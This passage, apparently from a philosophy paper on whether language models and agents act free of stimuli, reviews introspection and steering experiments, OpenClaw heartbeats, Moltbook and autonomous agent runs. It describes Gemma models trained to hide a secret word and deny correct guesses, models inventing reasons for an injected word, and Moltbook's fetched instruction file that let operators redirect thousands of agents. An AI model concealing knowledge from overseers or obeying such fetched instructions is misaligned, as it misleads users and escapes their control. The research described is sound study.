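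A model may pick its rhyme early without choosing the earlier words in the line to lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes experiments that pushed Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme. The larger models changed their last word. The researchers then removed the last word from the lines written under this influence and let the models finish them without interference. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the earlier words had hardly adapted to the new ending. The figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly.

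Simpler plans are easier to find. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* gives the example of a model that writes "an" instead of "a" because its activations already represent "accountant".

These results count against the view that a model just reacts to each word as it comes. After the first line of the couplet, the model had a state that represented a rabbit, although the text hadn't mentioned one, and changing that state changed the second line. Chomsky had this sort of thing in mind when he objected that Skinner had ignored the speaker's internal structure. But the first line and the weights produced the plan. If the model processes the same line again, the same features will be active at the line break, even if sampling later produces a different poem. The plan is therefore a step between the context and the output, and it doesn't make the output any less dependent on the context.

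### Noticing an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether several Claude models could detect changes to their own activations, using a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when the model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

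Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models reported one. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions. When Lindsey left out the explanation at the start and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness of the injection.

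In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations for the sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect. So the model's account of its intention depended partly on activations from before the word appeared. That account can also be wrong, since the model had never intended to say "bread".

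Lindsey also tested whether models could control their activations. The model was told to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The activation pattern for "aquariums" was stronger when the model was told to think about them than when it was told not to, though even then it was usually above its normal level. In Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the words the model wrote. The model represented a concept without expressing it, but the concept came from the prompt, which contained the word "aquariums".

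### What the reports of injection are worth

Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and later work suggests it is also crude. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to a well-known 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and invent an explanation.

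The models also made absurd claims. In 29% of its coherent replies under one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands. It also answered yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported thoughts being injected into itself more often than it made either of these claims, which is why Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections at all. In Lindsey's test, every trial was either normal or had an injection, so a model that merely noticed something odd would give the right answer. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but made the prompt odd, by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. The models still couldn't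 tell the two apart when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a possible answer. This is good evidence about those models, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used.

A specific mechanism does seem to detect disturbances. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it in Gemma3-27B, where one group of features produces the default answer "No", and a disturbance activates other features that suppress that group. The base model can't tell trials with a disturbance from normal ones. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Training may also hide the ability, since removing the part of Gemma's activations that leads to refusals raised its detection rate from 11% to 64%, with false reports in 7% of normal trials.

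The accuracy of these reports is not very important for stimulus-freedom, because an injected concept influences a model just as much whether or not the model notices it. The experiments are more relevant to Carchidi's requirement that free behaviour be intentional, because they show that a model's statement about its intentions can depend on something other than the transcript. They don't show that the model had intentions in Carchidi's sense, and anyone who already doubts that it did will see the false memory of choosing "bread" as a reason to keep doubting.

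### Changes that someone makes to the activations

An injected concept is a cause that isn't in the context, the weights or the noise, so the formula for an output has to include it:

*y* = *f*(context, weights, noise, changes to the activations)

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a model altered in this way, to the public. The company had found a feature in one of its models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and kept it at a very high level. As a result, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject.

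Golden Gate Claude's answers, like Grok's remarks about South Africa, seemed unrelated to the question. The full context would have shown a reader Grok's altered prompt, but it wouldn't have explained why Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge. To judge whether an output had an outside cause, one has to know both what text the model received and whether anyone was changing its activations.

As with Grok, the change didn't make the model any freer. Anthropic caused the talk of the bridge just as much as if it had written "always mention the bridge" in a system prompt. We wouldn't call a person freer because a surgeon produced their words by stimulating their brain. The case is still a counterexample to the claim that a model's output is always a function of its text input.

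### A secret word in the weights

A model can also hold secret information that is not in its context, if training has stored it in the model's weights. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of a Gemma model to play a game like Taboo, in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each copy had its own secret word. The training conversations contained hints about the word and wrong guesses from the user, but never the word itself, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

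The trained models gave sensible hints and almost never said the word. Asking for it directly failed every time. At the start of a conversation, beginning the model's reply with "My secret word is" revealed the word for only 15% of the models, even with ten attempts each. After three turns of play, this worked for 70%. Another language model that read only the hints guessed the word within ten attempts for 95% of the models. The researchers also checked which unspoken words the activations at one of the later layers made most likely. With five guesses per reply and ten replies, they found the secret word for 75% of the models.

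These models hold a state that their context does not contain, a secret word that the researchers chose and trained into the weights. They could, in principle, pass the forked Hangman test, since a model whose word is "smile" would have that secret in every copy of the conversation. In practice they would fail, because they were trained to deny even a correct guess. The model can't choose its word, however, and has the same one in every conversation.

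The same applies to "planet" in the Hangman experiments, except that nobody chose it deliberately. A model that always makes the same choice can answer consistently without a record of it, but a model that chooses at random each time needs one.

### Memories that change while the model runs

A piece of context is equivalent to a change in the model's weights, but it leaves the actual weights unchanged. Some experimental designs do change weights as the model reads. The best known is Titans, which Google researchers introduced around the start of 2025. It includes a small network that serves as a memory. As the model reads each piece of text, the software adjusts this network's weights, more strongly if the text is surprising, and lets older contents fade. Later designs, such as Google's Hope, have several memories that change at different speeds.

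Suppose a model's memory is a single number that starts at 0, and each time the model reads a token, the software replaces that number with the average of its old value and the token's value. If one copy of the model reads a 4 and then a 0, its memory goes to 2 and then to 1. If another copy reads two 0s, its memory stays at 0. The software then removes the first token from each context. Both copies now have the same context, a single 0, and the same original weights, but their memories differ, so they may answer the same question differently.

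The memory is a state that the current context doesn't contain, and it could hold a word that the model picked by chance and never showed the user. If the software let the model's private reasoning update the memory before deleting the reasoning, the Hangman theorem would no longer apply, because the host would have information besides the public conversation.

The state still has causes, however. If *m* is the memory, we can write the reply as

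*y* = *f*(context, *m*, weights, noise)

and *m* depends in turn on the original weights and everything the model has read or written since the memory started. As with the earlier turns of a conversation, we can substitute one formula into the other, and the memory disappears from the list. What remains is the whole history of the model's inputs, its starting weights and the random numbers along the way.

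That history may be impossible to recover from the memory alone. In the example, reading a 0 and then a 2 also leaves the memory at 1, so nobody could tell from the number which pair of tokens the model had read. An observer with a complete copy of the current context might therefore be unable to find out why the model said what it did. We are in a similar position with the friend in front of the painting, whose memories of last summer we can't inspect. This limits only what observers can find out, because an engineer who had logged the inputs and random numbers from the beginning could run everything again and get the same reply.

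Carchidi's claim that a model's output is a function of its input would need rewording for such a system, so that "input" includes text from long ago. Skinner's attempt to explain speech without looking inside the speaker would fail even more clearly for this system than for an ordinary model.

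## Agents that act without a new request

An agent may work while its owner is asleep. Suppose the sailing magazine tells its agent in March to keep the race calendar correct, and in July the agent emails a yacht club about a wrong date. Nobody asked for that email, and the reader at the club will probably assume a person decided to send it.

### What the model receives on each pass

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent designs, defines an agent by five operations that it repeats while working on a task. The agent takes in observations, updates its record of the current situation, chooses an action, acts, and adjusts to the result. The language model chooses the action, and ordinary software runs the tools and returns their results. The loop usually ends when the model writes a reply that doesn't call a tool.

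The table follows the magazine's agent through one check of the calendar.

| Pass | New text in the context | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system prompt, descriptions of the tools, saved notes, and the request "Check July's race dates" | A plan to compare the calendar with the clubs' websites, and a call to open the calendar |
| 2 | The calendar, which puts a regatta on 12 July | A call to open the club's website |
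| 3 | The website, which gives 19 July | An email asking the club which date is right, and a note to look for the answer |
| 4 | Confirmation that the email has gone | A short report to the magazine |

The input to each pass also includes everything from the passes before it, so by the third it contains the model's own plan and tool calls along with the club's website. The request triggered the email and set its subject. But the website was a cause too, because the agent would not have emailed the club if the website had listed 12 July, and the website's text reached the model only through a tool call by the model. An agent's own acts largely determine which stimuli it gets next, whereas in Skinner's experiments the psychologist decided when the light flashed.

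### Heartbeats and other triggers

When the loop ends, the agent does nothing until something starts it again. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, a timer called a heartbeat can do this. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat*, the timer normally goes off every 30 minutes. The software then sends the agent a fixed text in place of a user's message, with instructions to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md if it exists, follow it strictly, and not repeat old tasks from earlier chats. The text ends, "If nothing needs attention, reply HEARTBEAT_OK." The owner can use the file as a checklist, for example to have the agent look for urgent email, and can give each job its own interval.

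The owner sees very little of this, because the software discards a reply of HEARTBEAT_OK and the chat history hides both the timer's message and the acknowledgement. Suppose the agent replies HEARTBEAT_OK to 47 heartbeats, and on the 48th it writes that a ferry company has cancelled the owner's crossing. To the owner, the agent appears to have spoken first after a day of silence, but the full transcript shows that it has answered 48 messages in a row.

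Those 48 messages were identical, so the last reply differed from the others because of the ferry company's email. The timer causes the reply in the trigger sense, but the reply's content depends on the inbox, the checklist and the earlier conversation, which the agent normally receives in full at every heartbeat.

The owner's control is incomplete. The software doesn't call the model if HEARTBEAT.md is blank, but if the file is missing, the heartbeat still runs and the model has to decide what, if anything, to do. An owner can also let the agent rewrite the file. The agent then writes some of its own later instructions, although these depend on earlier inputs, the weights and chance, as a model's earlier replies in a conversation do.

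Other products use other triggers. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a timer that runs inside a conversation, with all its context, and separate scheduled jobs that each start in a fresh session. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports an overnight session that began with an automatic message that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Given no task, the agent picked its own jobs from built-in routines, under a policy that ruled out payments, outside publication and destructive changes. Sensors can also be triggers. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* mentions cameras that trigger an action when something like a person moves, and says that some companion robots for older people already work roughly this way.

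If the timer counts as part of the agent, then the agent starts itself, and Carchidi's premise that a model writes only when it receives input would still hold for the model but not for the agent. That wouldn't show that the agent is free, because an alarm clock also contains its own timer and nobody thinks it is free. But if being able to start without an outside signal isn't enough for freedom, that ability can't be the main thing language models lack.

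### Why Carchidi thinks agents are no freer

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* argues that tools and timers extend a model's productivity without giving it creativity. An agent can do more with its input, but it still needs an input to start, and its acts are predictably linked to inputs "even if some actions are separated by time". Carchidi points to Y. Liu and colleagues' 2025 catalogue of 18 agent designs. In some, agents criticise their own plans or vote on what to do, and in one, an agent uses data from its surroundings to anticipate what the user will want. Carchidi observes that in every case the agent serves a goal that people gave it. An ideal agent's acts would reflect the user's first instructions as fully as possible.

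The point about delay is right, since an email sent in July can be the result of an instruction given in March. The catalogue is weaker evidence because it reflects what people have wanted from agents. Engineers design agents to be useful to people, so an agent without a human goal was unlikely to be included.

An instruction can also lead to an action without specifying it. "Keep the calendar correct" doesn't mention yacht clubs or emails. People pay for agents that can work out what their instructions leave out. As agents improve, a short request may therefore determine less of what they do, even as their actions serve its purpose better.

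Carchidi considers the objection that a developer could start an agent at random, or build some randomness into its behaviour, so that no particular stimulus controls it. He replies that it means little for a machine to act just because it can. As with sampled text, the acts would also have to be intentional and appropriate. A random starting word would still be an input.

The other objection is that people could put agents in an open-ended environment and see whether creative behaviour appears. Carchidi treats Moltbook as the obvious candidate. He replies that people register the agents and direct them to particular subjects, that a periodic prompt called a heartbeat gets them to take part, and that their posts are appropriate only as a simulation of human social media. We can check most of this reply because it is about what happened on one website.

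### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes how agents joined. An owner sent their agent a link to a file of instructions. The agent read the file, ran the commands in it to download more files and register an account, and sent the owner a link for claiming it. The owner then posted a tweet to prove ownership.

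The instructions also included adding an entry to the agent's heartbeat checklist. Under this entry, if at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch another file from Moltbook's website and follow the instructions in it. The people who ran the site could therefore change what thousands of agents did by editing that file, which Willison considered a serious security risk.

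Owners described their agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, and other files held its checklist and memories. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) explains that the software assembles such files into the agent's system prompt when it runs. A set of instructions printed in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) grants an agent "FULL autonomy to act independently on Moltbook". The instructions also tell the agent to take initiative and that it is "better to engage than stay silent", so an agent that posts often under them is following them.

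Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered on Moltbook. They discussed whether they were conscious, published manifestos against humanity, promoted cryptocurrencies and founded a religion called Crustafarianism, whose first post announced that 63 seats for prophets remained. Willison found much of it predictable science fiction but some of it useful, such as an agent's guide to controlling an Android phone remotely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently, though Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that the screenshots he quoted were fake.

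### How much people directed the posts

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects several reasons for doubt. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Li then tried to use the timing of posts to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts by hand should post at irregular times.

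Li measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.30. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people. Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had spread widely, and none came from a clearly regular account.

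These percentages are less informative than they look. Li describes agents as deciding at each heartbeat whether to post. If an agent posts with probability *p* at each heartbeat, its score is the square root of 1 − *p*, so an agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, and only one that posts more than three-quarters of the time scores below 0.5. A two-day interruption can push an otherwise perfectly regular agent above 1. Regular posting doesn't rule people out either, because a person can write a script that posts on a schedule.

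Li cites a 44-hour shutdown of the site as validation of the method, but says in one place that the irregular accounts came back first and in another that the regular ones did. Li also treats the absurd humour of the first Crustafarian post as a sign of human writing, although language models can easily produce such humour.

The evidence is better for one of the six themes. Agents often wrote about "my human", a phrase that *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes as having no parallel in ordinary social media. Li found a likely source in the file that agents read when they joined, which included a suggestion to share something they had helped their human with that day. An observer who saw only the posts might have thought the phrase was a custom the agents had developed among themselves.

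*When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that an agent on Moltbook is closer to a programmable persona than to an independent actor, though it allows that some owners probably give their agents a lot of freedom. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, mostly people whose agents stood out. About half of those surveyed had supplied material of their own, and 45% had given the agent a persona. One owner first gave his agent the cost of food as a subject, then broadened it to finance when the agent's replies became repetitive. Another avoided setting a task and instead talked to his agent about books, which he described as giving it "a library card". A third was surprised by themes that he had "never explicitly told it" to write about.

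So Carchidi's description of people directing their agents to post on specific subjects fits only some owners. The surprising themes still had sources, including the owner's starting material, the model's weights and other agents' posts. Lai and colleagues can't say how much each contributed, and Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted a post.

They also measured how varied each account's output was from week to week, using 13.5 million posts and comments. The score is 0 for identical texts and about 0.89 for unrelated ones. Agents averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for similar Reddit users, and the agents' score fell during their first weeks on the site while the Reddit users' did not. Owners of the more varied agents were more likely to have changed the agent's model settings, tools or sources of information. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that much of the lasting variety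 on Moltbook came from people.

### Agents with no task

Moltbook's agents had a website to post on, but Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task. Each could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally only replied to messages. Whenever an agent finished a reply, the software immediately ran it again with its whole history, for ten cycles. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

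| Model | Runs that built a project | Runs that experimented on the agent itself | Runs that philosophised about the agent's nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 read about ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which a "negative pheromone" marks paths to avoid, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run code, so it checked the program by reasoning through it and found four faults. In another run, Gemini predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. When the cycle began, it read its notes instead, even though the prediction was in its context.

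The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." But it also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration, existing in cycles, and having to choose what to explore. An agent that has read this has some reason to explore, and its own unusual existence is the only subject the prompt supplies. The operator's replies mattered too. Opus began writing about how finite things have meaning after the operator mentioned being mortal.

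Since all six models got the same prompt, the differences between them probably come mostly from their weights, as they did with the near-empty prompts. The consistency within each model is less impressive, because Szeider ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, where three runs from the same prompt should start out much alike. Grok, however, followed a different pattern each time even though its temperature was 0. Small differences between its runs, perhaps from rounding or from the operator's answers, must have grown over the ten cycles.

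In a much larger experiment, *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed ten models in simulated public service settings with files to read, and recorded 93,594 turns. It classes 80.3% of the open-ended runs, which had no set task, as idle. The agent read at least some of the setting's records in 96.9% of these runs, but only 18.7% led to a product or a task of the agent's own choosing. Across the whole experiment, agents spent more than a quarter of all turns rereading files. With an explicit task, agents produced something in 86% of runs but opened the records in only half.

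The agent stated that it needed an instruction in 32.4% of the open-ended runs in these settings, compared with 1.2% in an empty test environment. The models had no task in either case, so the difference came from the surroundings, which still acted as a stimulus. Files that look like office work may suggest that someone is about to assign a task. The experiments show that when the input names no subject, the weights and the surroundings supply one, though the agent often does little. They can't show what a model would do without any input, because the software would then have nothing to run.

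### Whether a second model could free the first

If the problem is that a model has to wait for a person, we could connect it to a second model that reads its work and writes its next instruction. Each model would still need an input for every output, but the pair might run for weeks without any input from outside.

| Question | The first model | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| What starts each output? | The second model's latest message | Only the opening text, at the beginning |
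| What outside text affects the content? | Everything the second model writes | The opening text, and whatever the pair looks up |
| What would an engineer need to reproduce it? | The full context, the weights and the random numbers | The opening text, anything looked up, both sets of weights and the random numbers |

The verdicts differ because one model's output is an external input to the other model but internal to the pair. Carchidi's claim that an input controls every output can therefore be true of each model without being true of the pair. Similarly, every nerve cell in a brain responds to signals from elsewhere, but we don't conclude from this that the outside world controls what the person says.

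Running without outside input doesn't make the pair free, just as it doesn't make a wound clock free. Isolation also makes it harder for the pair's outputs to be appropriate, because the pair can't fit them to outside events it receives no information about. For example, the conversations between two copies of Claude drifted into bliss or strings of emojis. If the pair can read the news, it can respond to events again, but those events are then among its inputs.

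The second model could instead filter the first model's suggestions, which looks a little like a person thinking of a remark and deciding not to make it. Suppose the first model proposes Kittiwake 60% of the time, Gannet 30% and Petrel 10%, and the second accepts those names 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, respectively. Multiplying each pair of figures gives 6%, 15% and 9%, so the second model accepts 30% of all proposals. If the first model keeps proposing names until the second accepts one, the user gets Kittiwake 20% of the time, Gannet 50% and Petrel 30%.

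The filter has made the first model's most likely name the least likely. But engineers could train a single model to produce the names with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, which would give users exactly the same mixture. If that single model isn't free, it's hard to see how splitting the same behaviour between two models could make it free.

### Ten thousand agents and one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since 2000, there has been a million-dollar prize for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens,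 or roughly 13 million per agent.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes people repeatedly intervening in the agents' work, so it is not a clear case of a system continuing by itself after one request. The company gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. About 100 agents solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution, and replaced the model with a further trained version when one became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

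The agents also had a stored copy of the internet and drew on other people's mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on closely related problems, has asked whether drafts he put into Codex reached OpenAI's model. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped to improve its models. If it did, one cause of the proof was in the model's weights and would not appear in any record of the agents' messages.

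The initial request still explains why the agents worked on fluids, and without it there would have been no proof that week. The version of the problem they were given also mattered, because looking for a breakdown is a different task from ruling one out.

The request doesn't explain the proof, which describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The problem had been public for 26 years, and every mathematician who read it had received essentially the same request. The agents differed in their training, the earlier mathematics they could build on, the large amount of computing they used, and the hints they got along the way. A failed run would also have been caused by the request. Carchidi accepts this about mathematical discoveries in general, holding that right and wrong answers bear the same relation to the prompt. But then being caused by the request doesn't explain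 why this run succeeded.

The request also would not have let anyone predict the result. An engineer with every input, weight and random number could in principle have run a copy of the whole system, but the copy would have needed about as much computing as the original, so the engineer would have learned of the vortex no sooner than the agents did. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the cost of the original computing at several million dollars.

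A mathematician whose employer assigns the Navier–Stokes problem also works on it because of a request, but we don't usually say that the request caused the proof. Carchidi could answer that the mathematician is free to drop the problem and study knots instead. That is a real difference if agents can't do the same, but in its account, OpenAI doesn't mention whether any of the 10,000 agents left the assigned problem.
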